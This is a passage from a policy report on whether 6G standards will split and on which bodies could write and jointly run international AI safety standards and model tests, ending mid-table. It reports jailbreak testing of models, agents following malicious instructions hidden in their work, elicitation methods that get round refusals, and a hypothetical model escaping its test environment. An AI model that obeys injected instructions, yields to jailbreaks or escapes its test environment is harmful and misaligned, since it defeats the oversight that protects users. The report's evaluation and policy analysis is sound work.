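3GPP's own work shows little sign of a split. IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* reports that more than 590 delegates came to Singapore in June for the meetings that set the timetable. According to Ericsson, members will write the first 6G specifications between March 2027 and the end of 2028 and make them available in early 2029. They have already agreed on the basic radio signal and will largely reuse the 5G channel codes that Qualcomm and Huawei fought over in 2016.

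Companies from rival blocs also want the same kind of 6G standard. Qualcomm's *3GPP Release 20* lists 21 companies, including Apple, AT&T, Verizon, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile, that endorsed a principle of "lean and streamlined" standards with fewer optional features. 3GPP still meets in both China and the United States. Its working groups met in Dalian in May, according to Ofinno, and its next plenary meetings open in Boston on 7 December. Qualcomm first showed its prototype 6G terminal publicly at a Shanghai trade fair in November, less than four months after Washington launched the Call.

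The main open dispute is how operators should move from 5G to 6G. Muñoz (2026), in *El 6G se atasca por la falta de acuerdo*, reports that 3GPP failed to settle this in the autumn, when European manufacturers and Huawei disagreed, and postponed it to Boston. Many operators want 5G and 6G phones to share the same frequencies, with the network dividing the capacity between them from moment to moment. NGMN, an alliance of operators, calls this its preferred option. Its chairman, Laurent Leboucher of the French operator Orange, said it should become the only path in the standard if it performs well and does not force operators to replace their hardware. But *NGMN定调：MRSS是5G向6G演进的首选方案* (2026) ("NGMN sets the tone: MRSS is the preferred path from 5G to 6G"), from the Chinese trade outlet C114通信网, reports that NGMN still lacks enough information from suppliers about hardware and costs to reach a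 firm conclusion.

Although Huawei is on one side and the Europeans are on the other, this is more likely an ordinary commercial dispute between equipment makers than a fight between blocs. The companies that buy the equipment want to keep what they have. China Mobile founded NGMN with Vodafone, Orange and others, and in September NGMN's *6G Updated Key Messages* (2026) urged 3GPP to narrow the options early to limit fragmentation.

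Countries differ more visibly in their choices about how to use the common standard than in the standard itself. The United States opened the frequencies from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz to Wi-Fi in 2020, while China set aside the upper part of that range for mobile networks in 2023. One specification can cover both choices, but phones must then support more bands. China is also choosing its own quantum-resistant encryption, which 3GPP could include as an option, as it did with the Chinese algorithm in 5G. The analyst Téral regards disputes over spectrum and AI as a risk to the common standard (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*).

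A split would probably show up at the ITU, which accepts candidates for 6G radio technology from February 2027 to February 2029. 3GPP will submit its own. A government backing a second, incompatible candidate would be a much stronger sign of a split than any declaration. Even then, the split might not last. India's standards body won ITU approval for its own variant of 5G, which was meant to reach further in rural areas, and 3GPP then absorbed its main features into the common specifications.

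On 6G, then, 3GPP has so far kept all four kinds of neutrality, though governments will decide which frequencies and suppliers its text reaches.

### Who pays for a split

With two standards, the cost of each design is spread over fewer devices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $1.2 billion designing a 6G modem, the chip that connects a phone to the network, and that the world buys 1.2 billion phones. The design adds $1 to the cost of each phone. If the world splits into two incompatible blocs that buy 900 million and 300 million phones, and each needs its own modem at the same design cost, the design adds $1.33 per phone in the larger bloc and $4 in the smaller one. Buyers in the smaller bloc pay more, much as China Mobile's customers did with TD-SCDMA. Manufacturers could put both designs into every phone, as they did with Wi-Fi and WAPI, but then everyone pays for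 a feature that most people never use.

Countries outside both blocs might face the worst choice. They could buy from one bloc and accept that the other's phones would not work on their networks, or pay for equipment from both. The economics behind Lan's warning about developing countries are sound, although the warning serves Beijing's interests. Travellers would also get worse service, as they did with TD-SCDMA phones, which generally fell back to slow second-generation networks abroad.

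A separate standard would still be subject to patents, and the licensing promises that companies make in 3GPP would not automatically cover it. China News Service puts China's share of 6G patent applications at 40.3%. Applications are a crude measure, since many fail and many more cover nothing that ends up in the standard. Still, an allied 6G would very likely use some technique that a Chinese company had patented, and that company could refuse a licence or set whatever price it chose. Chinese companies building their own standard would face the same problem with patents held by Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia.

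Excluding a supplier costs less than abandoning the shared standard, but is still expensive. China News Service cites estimates that Chinese companies supplied between a third and 40% of Europe's 5G infrastructure, and reports that the United States has still not finished paying its operators to remove Chinese equipment. But an operator that replaces Huawei's base stations with Ericsson's doesn't have to replace its customers' phones, because both suppliers build to 3GPP's specifications.

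### Coalitions as ordinary politics

The best defence of the Call is that standards bodies have always worked through coalitions. A company needs supporters to start a project in 3GPP, so companies agree on positions in private before meetings. European regulators use CEPT to prepare common positions for the ITU's radio conferences. China coordinates through the IMT-2030 promotion group, which its industry ministry set up to organise Chinese 6G research. It is reasonable to expect Washington and its allies to coordinate in advance too.

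Signing the Call also gives no government an extra vote. The five 3GPP partners based in signatory countries could together outvote the Chinese and Indian partners, but they are industry organisations whose members include companies that want to keep selling in China. Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm compete with each other at least as hard as they compete with Huawei. Prior agreement can also help the common body, because it is easier to negotiate over one security proposal shared by 25 governments than over 25 separate proposals.

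This defence is convincing as long as the coalition accepts the result when it loses. China made no such commitment with WAPI in 2003, since its import rule would have applied whatever the IEEE decided. The Call contains no such rule, and its signatories explicitly keep their freedom to disagree. The cooperation among finance agencies deserves watching, though. If those agencies funded only networks with features that 3GPP's members had rejected, manufacturers would build to the lenders' requirements, and 3GPP's debates would matter less even though every company still had its vote.

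## Who would write international AI safety standards

The governments that signed the Call to Action on 6G are organising around 3GPP, a standards body that already works. No equivalent body exists for AI safety. Six existing bodies and initiatives could write or influence AI safety standards, but only three include both the United States and China.

| Candidate | Members | Who is missing | How it decides | Output so far |
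|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | The EU as a bloc, though its countries can join | One vote per country | Dozens of standards on AI in general |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | China, Russia, India | Consensus | Guidance on testing models |
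| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | Apparently the US and its main allies | Unclear | A founding agreement |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all UN states in the dialogue | Nobody formally, but the US opposed the panel | Experts report, governments discuss | No standards |
| Paris Call | Nine governments and about ten companies | The US, China, Google, Meta | Each signatory carries out its own promises | A declaration |
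| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Everyone else | Both must agree | A plan for talks and an incident channel |

### The committee where both countries vote

ISO and the IEC set up SC 42 in 2017 under JTC 1, the joint committee that accepted RISC-V International as a submitter last year. ISO lists ANSI, the American member, as the secretariat of SC 42 and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. The secretariat gives the United States administrative work but no extra vote.

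In August 2024 SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observers, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, by Kristina Fort. They included countries with no safety institute of their own, such as Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the Philippines. Its parent committee, JTC 1, also still includes rival states. JTC 1 (2026) lists China, Russia and the United States among the participating members for its May plenary in São Paulo, so ISO's 2022 decision to keep Russia as a member still holds. The previous plenary was in Chengdu, according to JTC 1 (2025).

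Neither the United States nor China could get a draft standard approved in SC 42 alone, and each would need many allies to block one. Under ISO and IEC rules, a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. If all 39 participating members of 2024 voted and nobody else did, ten votes against would defeat a draft, so China would need nine allies.

By August 2024 SC 42 had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more, on subjects including basic terms, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. Most of this work deals with AI in general, and Fort found little on the most advanced models, where the worst dangers are likely to appear first.

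SC 42 is also slow. It can only work on what its members propose, and ISO typically revises a standard every five years, although a committee may start sooner. Fort adds that the national bodies mostly lack deep AI expertise and depend on domestic experts, who often come from industry.

Of the six candidates, SC 42 comes closest to giving members an equal say, and no single government can dictate its texts. It is weaker on open access because an engineer needs a national body's backing to take part, and ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards.

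### The network of institutes

The AI safety institutes have the expertise that SC 42 lacks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies that focus on safety evaluations and have no regulatory powers. Nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) identified Germany and Italy as potential members, but they never joined in their own right.

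Several of the institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government, which took over as coordinator, said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

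AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out advice for people who test models, which NAAIMES members agreed on and published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, report how uncertain the results are, and check whether a model behaves differently in other languages. The members could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, and they left open how much testers should reveal.

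The network finished its first full guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul this summer. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, and elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance so that test results do not understate its abilities. The guidance is voluntary and meant for independent testers.

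China has no seat in NAAIMES and seems unlikely to get one soon. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation, and a Chinese institute could hardly join on those terms. Chinese developers can still download and use the guidance, so the network shares its results openly but restricts who takes part.

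The network would also have trouble making decisions independently, because its members are government bodies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sets CAISI's tasks, and CAISI would presumably leave the network if he told it to.

### China's institute and the Shanghai organisation

China has struggled to produce an obvious counterpart to the institutes. Araujo and colleagues found that an early candidate, the Chinese AI Safety Network, had little government involvement and no Chinese-language website. Fort pointed instead to two existing organisations that do similar work, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute.

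Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and research bodies, so it has plenty of expertise, but a foreign institute negotiating with it could not be sure it was dealing with the Chinese government.

The government has put much more diplomatic effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The named founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia, and China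 Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of these countries belongs to NAAIMES.

WAICO's founders want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. WAICO does not appear to have published voting rules or started any technical work. It may turn out to be mainly a development organisation, which would leave standards to others.

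Its founders could still influence standards in SC 42. If ten of them became participating members and voted together, they could block a draft in the example above. Brazil and Indonesia have their own interests and might well refuse to vote as a bloc. The same is true of the companies in 3GPP, but Lenovo still came under pressure at home.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. They summarise evidence and do not write rules. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and the United States voted against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all UN members can discuss the subject, but it cannot make binding decisions.

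In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from" and the dialogue gives each country a voice. He wants the two to lead to common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

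A day earlier, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres had asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

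A year is very short by UN standards, and Guterres can only ask. Every country already belongs to the UN, so nobody has to decide who may take part. But the UN has no technical staff to write a test, and US companies have had bad experiences with the ITU, a UN agency that does write standards. Fort reports that several important participants, including major American companies, left the ITU after criticism that weak procedures had let through poor or politically motivated proposals.

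### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands, ten companies and four civil-society groups. By the next day Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

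Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but no Chinese company did.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with shared technical standards and tools, and named NAAIMES as a place to make results comparable. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository. The repository might hold benchmarks, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

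The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth, and it does contain no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The bigger gap for standards is that the signatories have promised to use common standards but have no committee to write them, so somebody else will have to.

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. But a wider group may only be able to agree on a vaguer text. In February more than 80 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI, which MeriTalk describes as non-binding. Secure AI is one of its seven themes, which range from economic growth to training workers.

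### Washington and Beijing

In November 2023, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold talks again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They formally announced the dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington in September, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

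The White House calls its AI dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and now uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The two statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match almost word for word.

The incident channel between the United States and China will need some shared definitions. An official in Beijing who hears that an American model has escaped its test environment needs to know whether Washington regards that as an incident. Neither government appears to have announced a common standard or definition since September. If they do write one, the two governments that control most of the leading developers will have agreed on it without anyone else having a say.

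### Sorting a safety standard by sensitivity

Which of these groups should write a standard depends partly on what it contains. For example, a standard might describe how to test whether an AI model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

The work would begin with terms and steps for managing risk, which would teach a weapon maker nothing. The drafters would define "untrained person" and "serious incident", and require developers to name a responsible person, test before release and report problems within a set time.

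The next part of the standard is the test methods. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti for a randomised controlled trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. In a safer version, volunteers might attempt a harmless laboratory task, half of them with the model and half without. The standard could set the number of volunteers, the time they get and the way to count successes, and all of that could be public. But the best techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities may include ways to get round its refusals, which are also useful to criminals. The Canadian AI safety institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, recommends documenting methods openly while withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

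The danger threshold is the result at which a developer has to stop or add safeguards. Stating it usually reveals little sensitive information. The simplest thresholds are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, and the EU's law already sets one at 10<sup>25</sup>. But agreeing on the number is hard. In the proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Thresholds based on what a model can do are even harder to agree on because, as Righetti points out, a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect.

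Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Heim and Koessler, two of the researchers in that review, suggest revising them as often as every couple of months, which SC 42 could not do under its normal timetable.

The test questions on weapons, and above all the correct answers, are the most sensitive part. Publishing them could help an attacker, and models might learn the answers from the internet, which would make the test worthless. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes three tiers for information from biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts only and some that the developer keeps private. Information should move to a wider tier only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there.

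The publication exemption in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which covers information that is public or on its way to publication, works well for harmless information but poorly for dangerous information.

| Part of the standard | Who could safely see it | Does the publication exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and risk-management steps | Everyone | Yes |
| General test methods | Everyone | Yes |
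| Ways round a model's refusals | Trusted testers | No, if the body keeps them private |
| Danger thresholds | Everyone, though perhaps not the evidence behind them | Yes for the threshold, no for private evidence |
| Weapons questions and answers | A few vetted people | No, if the body keeps them private |

BIS's separate exemption for standards work helps with some of the private material. Participants could discuss an unpublished elicitation technique if it counted as low-level technology and the standard it served was meant for publication. Answers that contained technology BIS controls because of its use in biological or chemical weapons would not qualify. Publishing unclassified answers would take them outside the EAR and would be lawful in many cases, but it would be a terrible idea.

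Restricting membership to allies does not entirely solve this, because weapons questions are too sensitive even for a group of ten governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) concludes that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the rest of their network, withhold others and decide the remainder case by case.

### Like-minded states first, or rivals from the start

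Fort compares three groups that could write the standards: like-minded states, the United States and China with or without the others, and the worldwide membership of SC 42. She judges each group by how quickly it can respond to changes in AI, how widely others will accept its standards, and how much expertise it has.

The like-minded group would be the fastest, because its members trust each other and could revise a text whenever the technology changed. Fort thinks such states could agree on safety thresholds and shared tests more easily because they place a similar value on safety and civil liberties. They could then submit the result to SC 42, and other countries might copy it anyway because of the institutes' reputation. NIST's wish to counter authoritarian influence is a blunter argument for limiting membership to like-minded states.

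Some experts would leave out the United States too. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a private meeting in Ottawa where policy experts wanted a coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to take the lead. Some feared that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The first six governments behind the Paris Call resemble that coalition, but the experts' complaint would apply to any standard that needed American enforcement.

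Fort accepts that China might reject a standard written without it. China kept WAPI as a domestic standard after losing the ISO/IEC vote, which supports her concern. A safety standard written by like-minded countries could also lose a vote in SC 42, this time with China opposing it.

Scholefield and colleagues summarise the reasons researchers give for international AI agreements: the hardware supply chain is global, harm crosses borders, and competition tempts states to neglect safety. A standard that excludes one of the two leading competitors does little to reduce that temptation. Fort adds that a standard backed by both would probably spread because so much of the industry would already follow it. She suggests starting with plans for responding to incidents, which build trust and require sharing few secrets.

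Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" because AI cannot be left to a few countries or companies. This argument about legitimacy counts against a private deal between Washington and Beijing as much as against a Western club.

There are serious objections to including rivals. American officials suspect China of trying to manipulate international organisations, and China may not want to join a group full of American allies. A larger committee works more slowly, and a member that opposes the project can delay it from inside. Fort therefore regards her three membership options as parallel tracks, each for different kinds of standard.

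SC 42 can write standards for terminology and risk management with everyone present, as it already does, and only a very small group should handle weapons questions. The disagreement is about thresholds. Like-minded states could agree on a threshold faster, but if Chinese developers ignored it, American developers would be under pressure to ignore it too.

With 4G, China gave up its separate mobile standard and adopted LTE, largely because a common standard meant cheaper equipment and phones that worked abroad. A company that ignores an AI danger threshold loses no customers, and may gain some by releasing its model sooner. A country excluded from the first discussions of a threshold would therefore have much less reason to adopt the resulting safety standard than China had to adopt LTE, which makes it more important to include China in those discussions.

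The members would not have to agree on a limit at the start. A safety standard could fix how to measure a capability and let each government choose its own limit, as 3GPP does when it treats national requirements as options. Some governments would choose weak limits, but their developers would report results on the same scale as everyone else, so the weakness would at least be visible.

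## Why testing AI models together is harder than writing standards together

A shared scale for measuring a dangerous ability is useful only if somebody uses it, and measuring takes much more trust than agreeing on the scale. Standards writers in 3GPP or SC 42 bring proposals they expect to publish, but model testers need access to a company's most valuable product and should not show the company their questions in advance. If the model proves dangerous, the testers will also have evidence of that.

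### The five steps of a shared test

A testing body with American, British and Chinese staff might want to know whether an unreleased American model could break into a company's network on its own.

The testers first need access to the model. The simplest kind is an account on the developer's service, but the public version refuses many hacking requests and the service filters out others, so testers want a version with the filters off. CAISI, the American institute, had this kind of access to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A copy of the weights would be better, because the testers could run and alter the model without the developer watching. The developer owns all of this, and the safety institutes have mostly had no power to demand it, so they depend on staying on good terms with the companies. Araujo and colleagues reported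 criticism that this closeness might affect the institutes' impartiality.

The test questions belong to whoever wrote them, usually an institute with help from universities or other agencies. They have to stay secret even from the developer, which can read whatever reaches its servers. If a government has classified some of the questions, foreign colleagues can't see them, even if export law would allow it.

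The next step is elicitation, in which testers use better prompts, tools and larger budgets to get more out of a model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a short prompt from Z.ai, which was mainly about how to lay out the answer. The best techniques combine the testers' own software with advice from the developer. Both sides have reason to keep these techniques secret, because a method that gets more out of a model in a test will also get more out of it in a product.

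The raw results of a test are transcripts of everything the model tried. Testers need them to tell whether a low score means that the model failed, refused or ran out of time. In a hacking test, the transcripts may include a working attack on software that people still use. The transcripts also show how the model goes about a problem, which rival developers would like to copy.

The last step is the report, which can usually be public because success rates help an attacker very little. But a reader who has seen only the report has to trust everyone who handled the earlier steps.

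US export law treats testing AI models together differently from writing standards together. For testing, it matters whether the Chinese testers work for a company on the Entity List or for an unlisted government institute. It makes little difference whether they work in China or in the United States, because the rules on deemed exports also cover sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States.

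| What the testers would share | With a listed company | With an unlisted Chinese government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model over the internet | Traditionally not an export, though Commerce treated it as one in June 2026 | The same |
| Weights of a closed model | Needs a licence | Probably lawful, unless a military, intelligence or weapons use is involved or BIS has told the developer to get a licence |
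| Secret test questions | Need a licence if they contain technology under the EAR | Depends on the subject, and unlawful if classified |
| Elicitation techniques | Need a licence, unless the exemption for standards work applies | Usually lawful for low-level technology |
| Raw results | Need a licence if they contain software or technology under the EAR | Some attack tools and weapons knowledge need a licence |
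| Published report | Lawful | Lawful |

The exemption for standards work would help only a little, because confidentially testing one company's unreleased model is very different from writing a public standard.

The rules in the right-hand column are more permissive than one might expect. For an unlisted institute, the main obstacle is usually that the owner won't share, which an export control exemption can't change. The law still matters because the government can tighten it for a single company at short notice.

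### What remains of the controls on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a separate entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. The main parts it kept concern chips.

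So no control written specifically for weights seems to remain, but several general controls still apply. Unpublished American weights are subject to the EAR, so a developer needs a licence to send them to a company whose listing covers everything under the EAR. The restrictions on helping weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence also apply. Weights that a developer has published are outside the EAR, and anyone may pass on a copy.

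BIS can also send a single company a private letter saying it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, and that they often come before a public rule. Removing 4E091 did not change this power.

Using a model over the internet is a separate question, because the user never receives the weights. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the position in 2009 that a company could let foreigners run software on its American servers without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position without overturning it.

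The November rule's limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above a total of 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, one of the types CAISI uses. A single evaluation needs far fewer, so a Chinese tester who had the weights could probably still rent enough computing power abroad, unless the data centre's other Chinese customers had already put it over the limit.

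### The June letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and the company offered it only to selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

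Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

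The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. Lutnick's reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that officials thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic said that the government had described only a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the government did not publish its evidence. Relations were already bad. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance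 and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the legal basis was new. Lutnick relied on a power in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to control emerging technologies, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before. He also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use as an export, which contradicted BIS's published opinions. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models'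 reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. That supports some restriction, but it hardly explains one broad enough to cover a Canadian office worker.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it within three weeks, probably leaving the court little to decide, so the department's interpretation of its own powers remains largely untested.

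Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June, he let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

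Several departments review most additions to the Entity List, but they did not review the letter to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global work on AI safety. A more predictable procedure may now exist, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised its framework for new models in early August without publishing it.

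A shared testing body could not have kept working during those weeks. Its British and Chinese staff would have lost access at the same moment, partway through their tests, and its American staff would have lost it too because Anthropic had to switch the models off.

### Britain loses its access and gets it back

AISI works more closely with American developers than any other foreign institute does, but even its access has depended on Washington. When Britain asked for an exemption from the June order, the answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026).

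The trouble continued after the order ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. On 25 September, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would not get either company's next models.

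At first this looked like a commercial decision. Then, on 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If the report is right, the companies may have been following the US government's wishes in September. It is unclear what legal power the White House relied on, or whether it needed one, since a company that had lost two models for three weeks in June would be unlikely to ignore a request.

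Britain is a close ally with a well-funded institute that has done useful work for the companies. A body with Chinese members would start from a much worse position.

### What the institutes tested together

The network of safety institutes has nevertheless run joint tests, mostly by choosing models and questions that raise few of these problems.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented details when answering questions about a given document. Meta had published the model's weights, so each institute could run the same model without Meta's permission. Even so, small differences in method and in the model's settings affected the results.

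A larger exercise followed around the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore led the institutes in testing Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili, with more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Both people and another AI model graded the answers. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. A test that relied only on the automated grades could therefore have misjudged a model in the languages the testers knew least well.

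In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Every member of the network except the United States took part, nine in all. They tested both open and closed models but treated the exercise mainly as a way to find problems with the method, so the results are weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

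None of the three exercises produced a simple figure for how closely the institutes agreed. The pilot is still the most useful result for a body with rival members, because even three friendly governments, with the same public model and nothing to hide, had to work out why their numbers differed. Rivals would be tempted to suspect each other of cheating before checking the test settings.

Shared software can remove some of these differences. Inspect, a free program from AISI, is the closest thing AI testing has to a shared standard. CAISI uses it to run many of its tests, and anyone, including a Chinese institute, can download it.

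The institutes in the network kept an equal say, and each exercise produced methods that outsiders could use. Participation was not open, however, since China is not a member. The institutes could decide independently what to test as long as the model weights were public. With closed models, as AISI found, the developer decides what to test, and so does the White House when it chooses to intervene.

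### Testing Chinese models without asking

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, because the developers publish the weights. This is lawful even if BIS has put the developer on its Entity List, as it did with Z.ai (then called Zhipu) in January 2025, because downloading the weights sends nothing to the company.

CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious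 instructions hidden in their work.

| Model and developer | Evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
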